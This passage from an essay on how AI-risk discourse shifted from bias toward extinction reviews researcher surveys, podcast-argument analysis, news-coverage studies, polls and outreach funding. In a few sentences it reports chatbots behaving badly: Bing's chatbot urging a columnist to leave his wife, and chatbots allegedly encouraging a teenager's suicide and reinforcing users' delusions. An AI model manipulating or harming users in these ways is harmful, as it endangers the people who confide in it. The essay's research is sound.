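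Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation to the 2023 survey described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else, so committed worriers did not produce the result. But people who have hardly considered a question are also a weak source of probabilities, and Grace concedes that the numbers are rough. She defends using them more narrowly, to show that people were wrong to say no serious AI researcher worried about extinction.

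For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024, asking, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 4,260 completed surveys they kept, 3,718 included an answer to this question. They sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of answers, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%.

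O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention extinction gets, and it does show that few researchers think of extinction first. But the team coded worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%, and Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, says the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". Together, the two categories would be about as common as worries about jobs. Bias, the subject of so much reporting before 2021, came up in only 4.5% of answers, so anyone who concludes from this survey that researchers don't take extinction seriously would have to conclude nearly the same about bias.

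The London survey also had a low response rate. The team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 4,260 ended up in the analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while Grace puts it at 4%, which counts only those in the analysis.

The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher could think there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity in some distant decade and still worry most about fraud next year. Harris's listeners heard only the answers about probability, which came from a question that made respondents consider extinction whether or not they would have raised it. The other survey asked for respondents' single greatest worry, so it didn't record their other concerns.

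By 2026 people were more likely to quote individuals than surveys. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. It also cites Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% and Musk's of up to 20%. One person's guess is weaker evidence than a survey, but an interviewer can at least ask for the reasons behind it.

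### What Lex Fridman's guests disagreed about

Long interviews let guests give reasons for their views, and Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to catalogue those reasons in *Why They Disagree*. They analysed episodes 1 to 493 of Lex Fridman's podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. They extracted what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then used language models to break it into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models worked separately and a third combined their results. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The models also supplied any steps that a guest's argument needed but the guest hadn't stated. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and had no objection to 196.

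This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. Of those, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral, so regular listeners heard a good deal from both sides, unlike the audience of "The AI Dilemma". The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different guest and looked for the premises on which the two conflicted. They paid most attention to "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two guests settled everything else.

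| Type of premise | Share of all premises in the paired arguments (%) | Share of root disagreements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| Forecast | 10.7 | 25.7 |
| Current fact | 38.6 | 19.0 |
| Value judgement | 16.6 | 11.1 |

The two columns differ because guests disagreed about some kinds of premise more often than others. Forecasts and causes make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Guests mostly accepted the same facts about present AI systems and agreed that extinction would be terrible, but they differed over what would happen next and why.

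Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, were podcast guests in 2024. LeCun argued that people exaggerate the danger. He said each person's AI assistant would block AI systems built to manipulate people, like a spam filter. He added that new technologies have always prompted countermeasures, and that breakthroughs in AI would spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without an error for a century or more, while it rewrote itself and people attacked it. He said nobody has managed that with any complex program, and that humanity could not try again after extinction.

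Koçak and colleagues trace the conflict to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems can make one system's failure recoverable, and whether we can learn anything from the history of countermeasures about a disaster that nobody survives. They conclude that the two men's values don't clash, since both consider extinction unacceptable.

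LeCun concludes that the risk is manageable, and Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee safety forever. Both could be true. Someone who accepts that no guarantee is possible still has to decide how much risk to tolerate for AI's possible benefits, and that decision depends partly on values, though neither man put it that way.

The study also can't explain the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Its detailed comparisons cover existential risk, jobs and human relationships, but not discrimination or surveillance. They contrast optimists such as LeCun with pessimists such as Yampolskiy, and a researcher who studies wrongful arrests is neither in that sense. The sample is also limited to guests Fridman chose to invite.

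### Podcasts that questioned the premise

LeCun thought AI would become very powerful and remain safe. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna doubted that it would become very powerful. Bender was lead author on the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, and Hanna is director of research at Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. On their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, they take a paper, article or company announcement that makes large claims for AI and criticize it in detail, with a lot of jokes. They treat both predictions of doom and promises of abundance as advertising, because both make the product sound more powerful than it is.

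In an opinion article for *Scientific American*, Hanna urged policymakers to rely on research into the effects of institutions handing authority to automated systems, such as heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families. Hanna kept the older focus on accountability almost unchanged, with identifiable victims and institutions to blame. Hanna also brought back the question of whether anyone should use the system at all, which Harris and Raskin skipped.

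The two sides disagree about what the models can do. Raskin told his audience that calling them stochastic parrots "really minimizes it in a way that's not quite right". He showed an AI-generated picture of "Google soup", in which a plastic mascot was melting in a hot bowl, as plastic would. One picture proves little, but he was closer to the truth about where the technology was heading. Bender and Hanna are strongest on who is harmed by a bad system and who profits from the excitement, but dismissing a danger on the grounds that AI can't do much becomes less persuasive as AI improves.

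In 2025 Vox released *Good Robot*, a podcast series about both communities. Its host, Julia Longoria, came to the subject as an outsider and spent time with people who feared superintelligence and with people who studied the harms AI was already causing. Listeners could hear each side's case from the people who believed it, which neither "The AI Dilemma" nor *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* offered. But a story about two camps encourages listeners to pick one, and someone who fears both wrongful arrests and runaway machines doesn't clearly belong to either.

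## How large the shift was in news, podcasts and public opinion

Researchers who counted news articles found a smaller shift toward existential risk than the prominent extinction warnings of 2023 might suggest. In a sample of news from 27 countries, existential risk came up in about 7% of the articles that described harms from AI, compared with 13% for discrimination and 25% for economic harms such as lost jobs.

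### Three kinds of shift

A "shift" towards catastrophe in discussion of AI risk could mean that the media covered catastrophe more, that catastrophe took up a larger share of the coverage, or that it replaced coverage of bias and surveillance. These can differ when total coverage grows, for example if a newspaper publishes 100 articles about the dangers of AI one year and 600 the next.

| Main subject | First year | Second year |
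|---|---|---|
| Bias and surveillance | 40 (40%) | 120 (20%) |
| Catastrophe | 5 (5%) | 90 (15%) |
| Other dangers | 55 (55%) | 390 (65%) |

Coverage of catastrophe grows in both number of articles and share. The number of articles about bias and surveillance triples, but their share halves, so a chart of percentages would make coverage of the subject appear to be shrinking.

The table can't show whether catastrophe displaced the older subjects, because we don't know how many articles about bias the newspaper would have run without the extinction stories. It might have run 200, because reporters would have had more time, or only 80, because the extinction stories got editors interested in AI in the first place. Even a fall in the number of bias articles could have other causes, such as police forces giving up face recognition. Experiments that give people different articles to read can test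 for displacement more directly, but only in readers' minds, not in newsrooms.

Researchers need data from the same outlets over several years to measure growth. To measure changes in each topic's share, they also need fixed categories that include both bias and extinction. Few of the studies so far have both.

### The news before ChatGPT

The best count for the 2010s is in *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022), which covers 3,098 articles about AI published by the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between January 2010 and May 2021. Nguyen and Hekman used software to search the articles for words that signal four kinds of risk, such as "racism" for data bias and "privacy" for surveillance. They found data bias in 931 articles (30%), surveillance in 756 (24%), cybercrime or cyberwar in 621 (20%) and false information in 279 (9%).

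The software also grouped the articles by main subject. One group of 294 articles was about how governments should deal with AI. It grew from two articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Of the 294 articles, 204 mentioned bias and 175 mentioned surveillance. When these outlets wrote about regulating AI, bias and surveillance were the usual reasons, which supports the view that between 2018 and 2021 they were the dangers most often presented as real and in need of a remedy.

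The study did not include extinction among its four risks, so it can't be used to compare coverage of bias with coverage of extinction. An article about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would have counted only if it also used a word from one of the lists. The largest group, with 691 articles, was about robots in culture, including novels, films and art. This fits the complaint from AI ethics researchers that people pictured AI as science fiction. Nguyen and Hekman caution that the *Times* and the *Guardian* lean left, and that outlets further to the right may have covered AI differently.

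### What changed when ChatGPT arrived

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage over equal periods before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. It draws on 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold.

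Ryazanov and colleagues used software that labels the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning or someone being at risk. Before ChatGPT's release, 37.7% of the articles had at least one sentence about danger, and afterwards 44.8% did. Multiplying these shares by the monthly article counts gives about 50 articles a month that mentioned danger before the release and about 377 after it. Most of that increase came from the growth in AI news as a whole, since the share rose only modestly.

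The sentences about danger also changed. Two people each read 400 of them, half from before the release and half from after. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Many of the later sentences were about practical threats such as email fraud and cheating in exams. Others mentioned the dangers of AI without naming any, and their share roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

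Those vague sentences may be evidence that fear of extinction had spread, but a phrase like "the risks of AI" could remind one person of the Terminator and another of Robert Williams's wrongful arrest. Warning language also became three times as common relative to everything else, and references to executives and political leaders became more frequent. These changes offer a little more support, and both fit a spring in which famous people signed open letters.

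The sixfold increase may be too high, because Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones, and only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from before the release. The study period also ended on 31 May 2023, the day after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, so it includes the most intense weeks of coverage about extinction but not what followed.

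Coverage looks calmer in a larger collection that runs to November 2023, and much of it wasn't about danger. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, sorted 24,827 articles about chatbots and similar systems by topic and tone. The main topics were business, new products from technology companies, regulation and security, and education. The tone was mostly neutral or positive, except in articles on regulation and security, which tended to be neutral or negative. Some of the positive tone comes from companies themselves, because about an eighth of the collection came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute press releases.

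### Opinion pages in Sweden

The study that comes closest to testing displacement is *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a small study of 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Three of the researchers read the pieces and decided whether each one's central argument was about a short-term risk, a long-term risk or neither. They defined short-term risks as concrete problems, such as police use of unreliable face recognition, and long-term risks as hypothetical or existential.

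Thirty-one pieces were about short-term risks, 11 about long-term risks and 32 about neither. Both kinds of risk article became more common after ChatGPT's release, but those about short-term risks increased more. If warnings of extinction had been crowding out coverage of present harms, a larger increase in articles about long-term risks would have been more likely, especially in a country whose journalists sometimes consult Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute as an expert.

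Eleven articles are very few, and one mathematician wrote four of them. No computer scientist or politician wrote any. The short-term category also combined bias with job losses and political misinformation, so coverage of bias could have fallen as coverage of those subjects rose, without changing the total. Still, the evidence suggests that in Swedish opinion pages, at least, articles about catastrophe added to those about short-term risks rather than replacing them.

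### How much of the news about harm was about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to summarise every negative effect of AI described in English-language news articles from January 2022 to October 2024. This left 16,312 articles that described at least one. The model then sorted the effects into categories, and an article could count in several.

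Share of articles about AI's harms that mentioned each category (%):

| Category | North America | All regions |
|---|---|---|
| Societal risks | 50.9 | 50.6 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Cognitive risks | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| Content safety risks | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| Existential risks | 6.7 | 7.2 |

Existential risks here include extinction, loss of control and AI systems that work against human interests. Allaham and colleagues conclude that news organisations cared more about harms already happening than about what public figures said about superintelligence.

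Existential risk did appear less often than societal risks, but comparing 6.7% with 50.9% exaggerates the gap because "societal risks" is a very broad category, covering lost jobs, unstable financial markets, election lies, deception and damage to journalism. Across the whole sample, economic harms appeared in 25.3% of articles and deception and manipulation in 18.5%. Privacy appeared in 13.6% and discrimination in 13.0%, both within the legal category. Existential risk was therefore a little over half as common as discrimination, which is a lot of coverage for a disaster that has never happened and had to compete for space with lawsuits and layoffs.

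These percentages are averages over almost three years, including the 11 months before ChatGPT, so they don't show whether coverage of extinction was steady or came mostly in one burst in the spring of 2023. The model's labels are also rough. When the researchers compared them with 1,060 labels assigned by people, agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They kept only the categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the relevant cases. The data also lacked most articles behind paywalls.

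A second study by the same team shows how much the figures depend on the categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) applied a similar method to six countries over the same period but sorted the harms with a different list. That list puts extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with ordinary unreliability, such as a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break. This category appeared in 20% of the American articles. Someone could quote the 20% to show that the news was full of AI safety, or the 6.7% to show the reverse, though both figures come from much the same body of news.

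### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

The second study also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the 7,893 articles in the study, about 970 came from left-leaning outlets and 460 from right-leaning ones. Most of the rest came from outlets nearer the centre.

Share of articles about AI's harms that mentioned each category (%):

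| Category | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 36.7 | 25.7 |
| Malicious use | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9 | 36.1 |
| Misinformation | 21.6 | 20.8 |

Discrimination was more prominent in right-leaning outlets, although left-leaning groups had led the campaign against biased algorithms. The explanation is that the two sides covered different kinds of bias. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about an eight-months-pregnant woman whom police arrested because face recognition had wrongly identified her as a carjacker. Right-leaning outlets wrote that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives, that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour, and that moderation software was quicker to flag negative comments about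 women than the same comments about men.

Bias was still a popular complaint in 2024, but some of the people making it had different victims in mind. A researcher who only counted uses of the word "bias" in 2018 and 2024 could miss this change.

The two sides also differed over what counted as a safety failure. According to Allaham and colleagues, left-leaning outlets focused on software that worked badly, while right-leaning outlets wrote about systems that might cause mass harm, escape human control or wipe out humanity. The team's earlier study suggests a modest difference in the same direction. Across all regions, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. The small gap offers some reassurance to researchers who had worried that AI safety would become associated with only one American party.

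### What counts as one story about AI

The shift is hard to measure partly because researchers must decide what to count. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues proposed dividing stories about AI into four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks, and effective accelerationism, the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible. The scheme usefully includes optimists, whom a study of harms leaves out. But many texts would be hard to place in a single category. The pause letter, for instance, would fit at least two.

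In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) treat such themes as building blocks that people can combine. They analyzed 371,312 newspaper articles published from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.39 million tweets posted by verified accounts from January 2018 to April 2023. Software grouped words that appear in similar contexts, and the researchers named each group. On Twitter, the words closest to the group named "Surveillance" included "cameras", "police" and "facial recognition", while those closest to "Existential Risk" included "take over", "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out".

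This approach can follow a theme through a huge amount of text over a long period. Anthis and colleagues tracked 36 of the Twitter themes by measuring how often up to 50 related words appeared, relative to other words. This measures a theme's share of the discussion, so surveillance could fall by this measure even as the number of tweets about it rose. The method can also confuse subjects, since a tweet saying robots will take over people's jobs is about employment but uses the vocabulary of existential risk. In the newspapers, the group labelled "X-risk Campaigns" had "autonomous weapons" among its closest words, which suggests it picked up the campaign against killer robots as well as warnings of extinction.

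The tweet data ends on 20 April 2023, because Twitter then closed the service researchers had used to collect it. It covers the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, but not Hinton's resignation or the statement on extinction. It lacks the months that would best show whether the attention lasted.

Anthis and colleagues also interviewed people who work with AI, in 2021 and again in 2023. The participants were mostly managers, data scientists and engineers recruited through LinkedIn events, so they were probably more engaged with AI than most people in the industry. They raised harms such as racial bias, environmental damage and the power of large technology companies, much as AI ethics researchers had for years. One software engineer said in 2023 about hearing words like "catastrophic": "I switch off completely". The interviews can't show how common that reaction was, but they show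 that some people in the industry still had the older worries after news coverage had shifted to catastrophe.

### Podcasts

Counting is harder for podcasts because someone has to transcribe hundreds of hours of speech first. Dollman (2025), in *AI Talk as a Fraction of Podcast Discourse*, did this as a course project on AI governance for four shows that follow AI closely but also cover other topics: the *80,000 Hours Podcast*; *All In*, whose hosts include David Sacks, by then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork*; and *The Ezra Klein Show*.

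AI took up a growing share of *80,000 Hours* episodes, as its hosts intended. Klein had interviewed Sam Altman before ChatGPT existed and took the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, but surprisingly few of his episodes were about AI, so Dollman plotted their number instead of a percentage. A listener might easily have remembered the show as being full of AI, since a few striking interviews can stand out among hundreds about other subjects.

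The results for the four podcasts aren't comparable because each was measured differently. Dollman used the show's own keywords for *80,000 Hours* and the time stamps that mark each topic for *All In*. The *Hard Fork* figures came from sorting sections of the transcripts. For Klein's show, Dollman judged each episode as a whole from a large sample of its text.

More importantly, the project measured how much the shows talked about AI, not which risks they discussed. An hour about chip exports counts the same as an hour about human extinction. The project can therefore show that interest in AI grew on *80,000 Hours*, but not that listeners moved from one kind of fear to another. Dollman called the first version "a promissory note" and planned to measure next how much of the talk was about AI safety.

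In the study of Lex Fridman's guests, about 11% of the guests' conclusions about AI's risks and effects concerned existential risk. That isn't far above the 7% in news about AI harms, though the two figures measure different things.

### Opinion polls

Polls go back further than news studies, but pollsters have often changed the question. A few words can greatly affect the answers, as may have happened in the 2022 AI Impacts survey.

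In June 2018, while newspapers were covering *Gender Shades* and Amazon's Rekognition, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov. They asked how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run if machines could do almost every economically useful task better than a typical person. Twelve per cent chose "extremely bad", with possible human extinction as the example, and another 22% chose "on balance bad". About 26% expected a good outcome. The news at the time gave people little reason to think advanced AI might be disastrous, so those who did may have got the idea from films.

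Monmouth University asked about extinction more directly, using the same question in two polls. It asked Americans how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In April 2015, a few months after the warnings from Musk and Hawking, 44% were very or somewhat worried. In January 2023, 55% were. The second poll came after ChatGPT but before Yudkowsky's appearance on *Bankless*, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation, so a majority said they were worried about extinction before the 2023 campaign had properly begun. But it is easy to say you are worried, and few of these people had probably thought about the question before being polled.

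The Pew Research Center has the longest regular survey series. It asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

| Pew survey | More concerned (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 11 |
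| June 2025 | 50 | 10 |

Concern rose by 14 points in less than eight months and then stayed at that level for two years. Pew's series is good evidence that Americans became more uneasy about AI in 2023, but weak evidence about why. The rise coincided with the extinction warnings in the news, but also with ChatGPT becoming popular and with stories about cheating, fraud and lost jobs. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so a teacher frustrated by essays written with chatbots would give the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

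Comparing the two long-running questions also suggests that fear of extinction changed less than the headlines did. Monmouth's figure rose 11 points in eight years, from an already high starting point. The biggest change between 2018 and 2023 may have been that reporters, officials and scientists became more willing to treat that fear as a respectable subject.

### 2025 and 2026

The newest article in these news collections dates from October 2024, so the evidence for 2025 and 2026 is looser. Much of the alarm in those years has been about how chatbots affect people who confide in them, especially children. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The next month the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.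 Anthis and colleagues (2026) list dependence on chatbots and "delusional spirals", in which a chatbot reinforces a user's false beliefs, among the technology's risks to mental health.

Such stories were already appearing in 2023. Ryazanov and colleagues noticed reports of chatbots harming people's mental health within six months of ChatGPT's release, and Aza Raskin described his test of Snapchat's chatbot that March. In the news up to October 2024, the category that includes mental health and over-reliance was about twice as common as existential risk.

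Coverage of the chatbot cases is closer in form to the reporting of 2018 to 2021 than to that of 2023. There are named victims and companies to hold responsible, and a court can order a remedy, as in the case of Robert Williams. But the harm is different. Williams's complaint was that face recognition, which he never chose to use, had mistaken him for someone else. The young people in the chatbot cases often used the product willingly, for hours, and the complaint is about how it interacted with them.

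Jobs have also become prominent, and they started from a high level of attention, since economic harms were the largest of the specific subjects that Allaham and colleagues reported. A story about unemployment can fit either of the older accounts, because it may be about an employer who replaces staff with unreliable software or about machines that will soon do everything better than people.

In 2026, AI researchers were still publicly giving their odds of human extinction from AI. The topic now competes for attention with chatbots, children and jobs. All of these probably get more coverage than biased face recognition, though this is an impression and not based on a count.

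## What caused the shift

Many Americans were already worried in 2015 that AI might one day threaten the human race. This section explains why scientists, reporters and officials began to treat that fear as a serious subject between February and May 2023, and why they kept discussing it afterwards.

People usually explain the shift with some mixture of six explanations, which makes each one hard to test. Taken separately, they imply different things about when the shift should have happened, who should have been speaking and where.

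| Explanation | When | Who | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Soon after the public could use strong models | Anyone who had tried one | Everywhere, on every AI topic |
| Messengers | When respected people spoke out | Leading scientists, company heads | Outlets that report what authorities say |
| Organised money | Gradually, after the grants | People the grants paid for | Funded channels first |
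| Company interest | When companies had products to sell and rules to influence | Executives | Business news, legislative hearings |
| News values | Whenever a dramatic story appeared, fading with its novelty | Whoever made the boldest claim | Outlets that depend on large audiences |
| Competition among experts | When governments started writing rules | Rival groups of specialists | Committees, summits, official reports |

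### A product anyone could try

The timing of the shift fits the release of ChatGPT well. Ryazanov and colleagues found that monthly AI coverage rose about sixfold afterward on the news sites they studied. The pause letter came two weeks after GPT-4, and Hinton said that recent language models had changed his mind. Coverage also grew on subjects that no safety nonprofit was promoting, such as email fraud and cheating on exams.

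Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communications researcher who criticised "The AI Dilemma", blames the shift largely on an organised campaign, but even her Techdirt history of the year, *2023*, starts with products. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told reporters that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient and compared it to a clever child. The press was sceptical, and no wave of extinction stories followed. ChatGPT came out five months later. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot urged the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Weiss-Blatt considers this a turning point.

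Lemoine's claim was about sentience, not danger, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that public access mattered at least as much as capability. Forecasters on Metaculus had already moved their predicted dates for general AI earlier in the spring of 2022, when companies announced models that few outsiders could use. ChatGPT later gave the wider public a reason to revise its own expectations.

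ChatGPT's release doesn't by itself explain why public concern turned to catastrophe. According to Techdirt, the first articles were about copyright in AI-generated art and students who handed in chatbot essays, and New York City's schools blocked the program. Those worries could have remained the main ones. Growing capability alone doesn't explain how much people talk about extinction either. AI has become far more capable since 2023, yet extinction now competes for attention with jobs and chatbots' effects on children.

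### Hawking and Musk, then Hinton and Bengio

Earlier warnings about AI from specialists and famous people had not made extinction an ordinary news subject. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) begins its history with Alan Turing, who raised the possibility of machines taking control in 1951. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 about machines whose purposes might not match their owners'. *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* (Galanos) describes how Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had little or no experience of programming AI, popularised doomsday scenarios and influenced policy debate between 2014 and 2018.

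By 2023, the people warning of catastrophe included some who had built the technology, and their audience had used it. The effects of these two changes are hard to separate, but two responses from the White House press secretary allow a rough comparison. She laughed at Yudkowsky's prediction in March and answered seriously in May, after Hinton, Bengio and the heads of AI companies had signed the statement on extinction. GPT-4 was already out both times, so better models don't explain the change in her tone. The change in who was giving the warning might explain it, but so might two months of news coverage.

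The influence of the messengers is hard to separate from that of the technology, because Hinton gave the language models as his reason for changing his mind. Campos and Schiff also place the technology first in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the donors and organisations concerned with extreme AI risks. In their account, new products made the public aware of AI, and then the pause letter, Hinton's resignation and the one-sentence statement amplified a concern that was already growing.

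### Who paid for outreach

Open Philanthropy began its programme on AI risk in 2016 and had given the field $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. The money paid to train young researchers, support academics, organise conferences and keep institutes such as MIRI running. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent a decade paying nonprofits to persuade elite institutions, and the people those nonprofits trained found jobs in laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Sponsored videos for the general public were a later change of strategy.

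Grant databases show the same order. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $285,000 to Rational Animations, the cartoon channel that Robert Miles narrates, as part of a programme for "growing the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy gave it another $1 million in May 2023, after the pause letter. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* lists a third grant, of about $1.5 million. (Good Ventures is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants.)

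The Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI and places them in newsrooms, first ran in 2023, according to Manifund. Open Philanthropy first announced a $575,000 grant for it, and Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship* gives a later total of $999,000. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists the Future of Life Institute as a donor in 2024 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a donor in 2024 and 2025. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

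Donors also funded AI ethics, and they began funding public outreach on it earlier. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and others launched a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Omidyar Network (2017) announced the first $7.6 million from the fund that July. Most went to Harvard and MIT, but AI Now and the organisers of the fairness workshop that became FAT\* also received money.

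Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League also relied on foundations. The Ford Foundation began funding its research and "creative science communication projects" in June 2019 and had given it a total of $2.3 million by August 2023. The MacArthur Foundation's *YarnLabs* records $25,000 for the league's trip to the Sundance premiere of *Coded Bias*.

The Ford Foundation also gave a grant to the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports reporting, to train 1,000 journalists. Ford says the aim is "refocusing policymaking discourse on real-world stories rather than hypothetical scenarios". Like the grants to Rational Animations, this is an open attempt to change what people worry about.

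Selected grants for outreach and journalism:

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to August 2020 | Ford Foundation | Algorithmic Justice League (three grants) | $412,000 |
| 2020 | MacArthur Foundation | Algorithmic Justice League, for Sundance | $25,000 |
| May 2021 | Ford Foundation | Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 |
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | $285,000 |
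| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | $1,000,000 |
| August 2023 | Ford Foundation | Algorithmic Justice League | $1,330,000 |
| September 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Tarbell Fellowship | $999,000 |
| February 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Rational Animations | $1,495,355 |
| April 2024 and May 2025 | Ford Foundation | Pulitzer Center | $525,000 |

The table can't show which community spent more on publicity, because the league also used its money for research, and donors to AI safety supported whole organisations such as 80,000 Hours, whose podcast was one of several projects. It does show that nearly all of Open Philanthropy's listed money came after the pause letter. Campos and Schiff found a similar order in policy work, where the foundation rapidly increased its grants once AI had become a public issue. In both cases, funding seems to have been a result of public attention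 at least as much as a cause of it.

Total spending is also hard to compare. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar announced a joint initiative. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) says they were "collectively contributing more than $200 million". But Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says they already "have $200 million invested", so it is unclear how much was new. The money also covered elections, workers' rights and useful applications of AI. On these figures, one funder had given more to AI safety than the ten foundations had to all of those subjects.

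The ethics side's funders have since promised more money. In October 2025, ten foundations, most of them among those earlier funders, announced Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation describes as a five-year, $500 million initiative. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists another $500,000 for the Pulitzer Center to help journalists report on AI.

Money mattered in the spring of 2023 because it had created organisations that could act quickly. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to Weiss-Blatt's Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. By Weiss-Blatt's count in Techdirt, Open Philanthropy supplied over 90% of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement on extinction. Both the institute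 and the center had paid staff who could write a text, collect signatures and answer reporters' calls. But the donation had not brought the institute a mass audience, as its newsletter still had few subscribers when the letter appeared.

Later campaigns have shown that money can buy an audience, and this spending may be keeping AI risk in public view, but it came far too late to have caused the shift. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science show *SciShow* got 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Around the end of 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was still hiring someone to "help build the strategic communications capacity"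 of the AI governance field.

The grants may also have unintentionally affected when the shift happened. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT. Campos and Schiff report that some people in AI safety think this money helped the company succeed and so sped up the technology they feared. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave a safety-minded donor some influence.

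### Weiss-Blatt's "AI panic"

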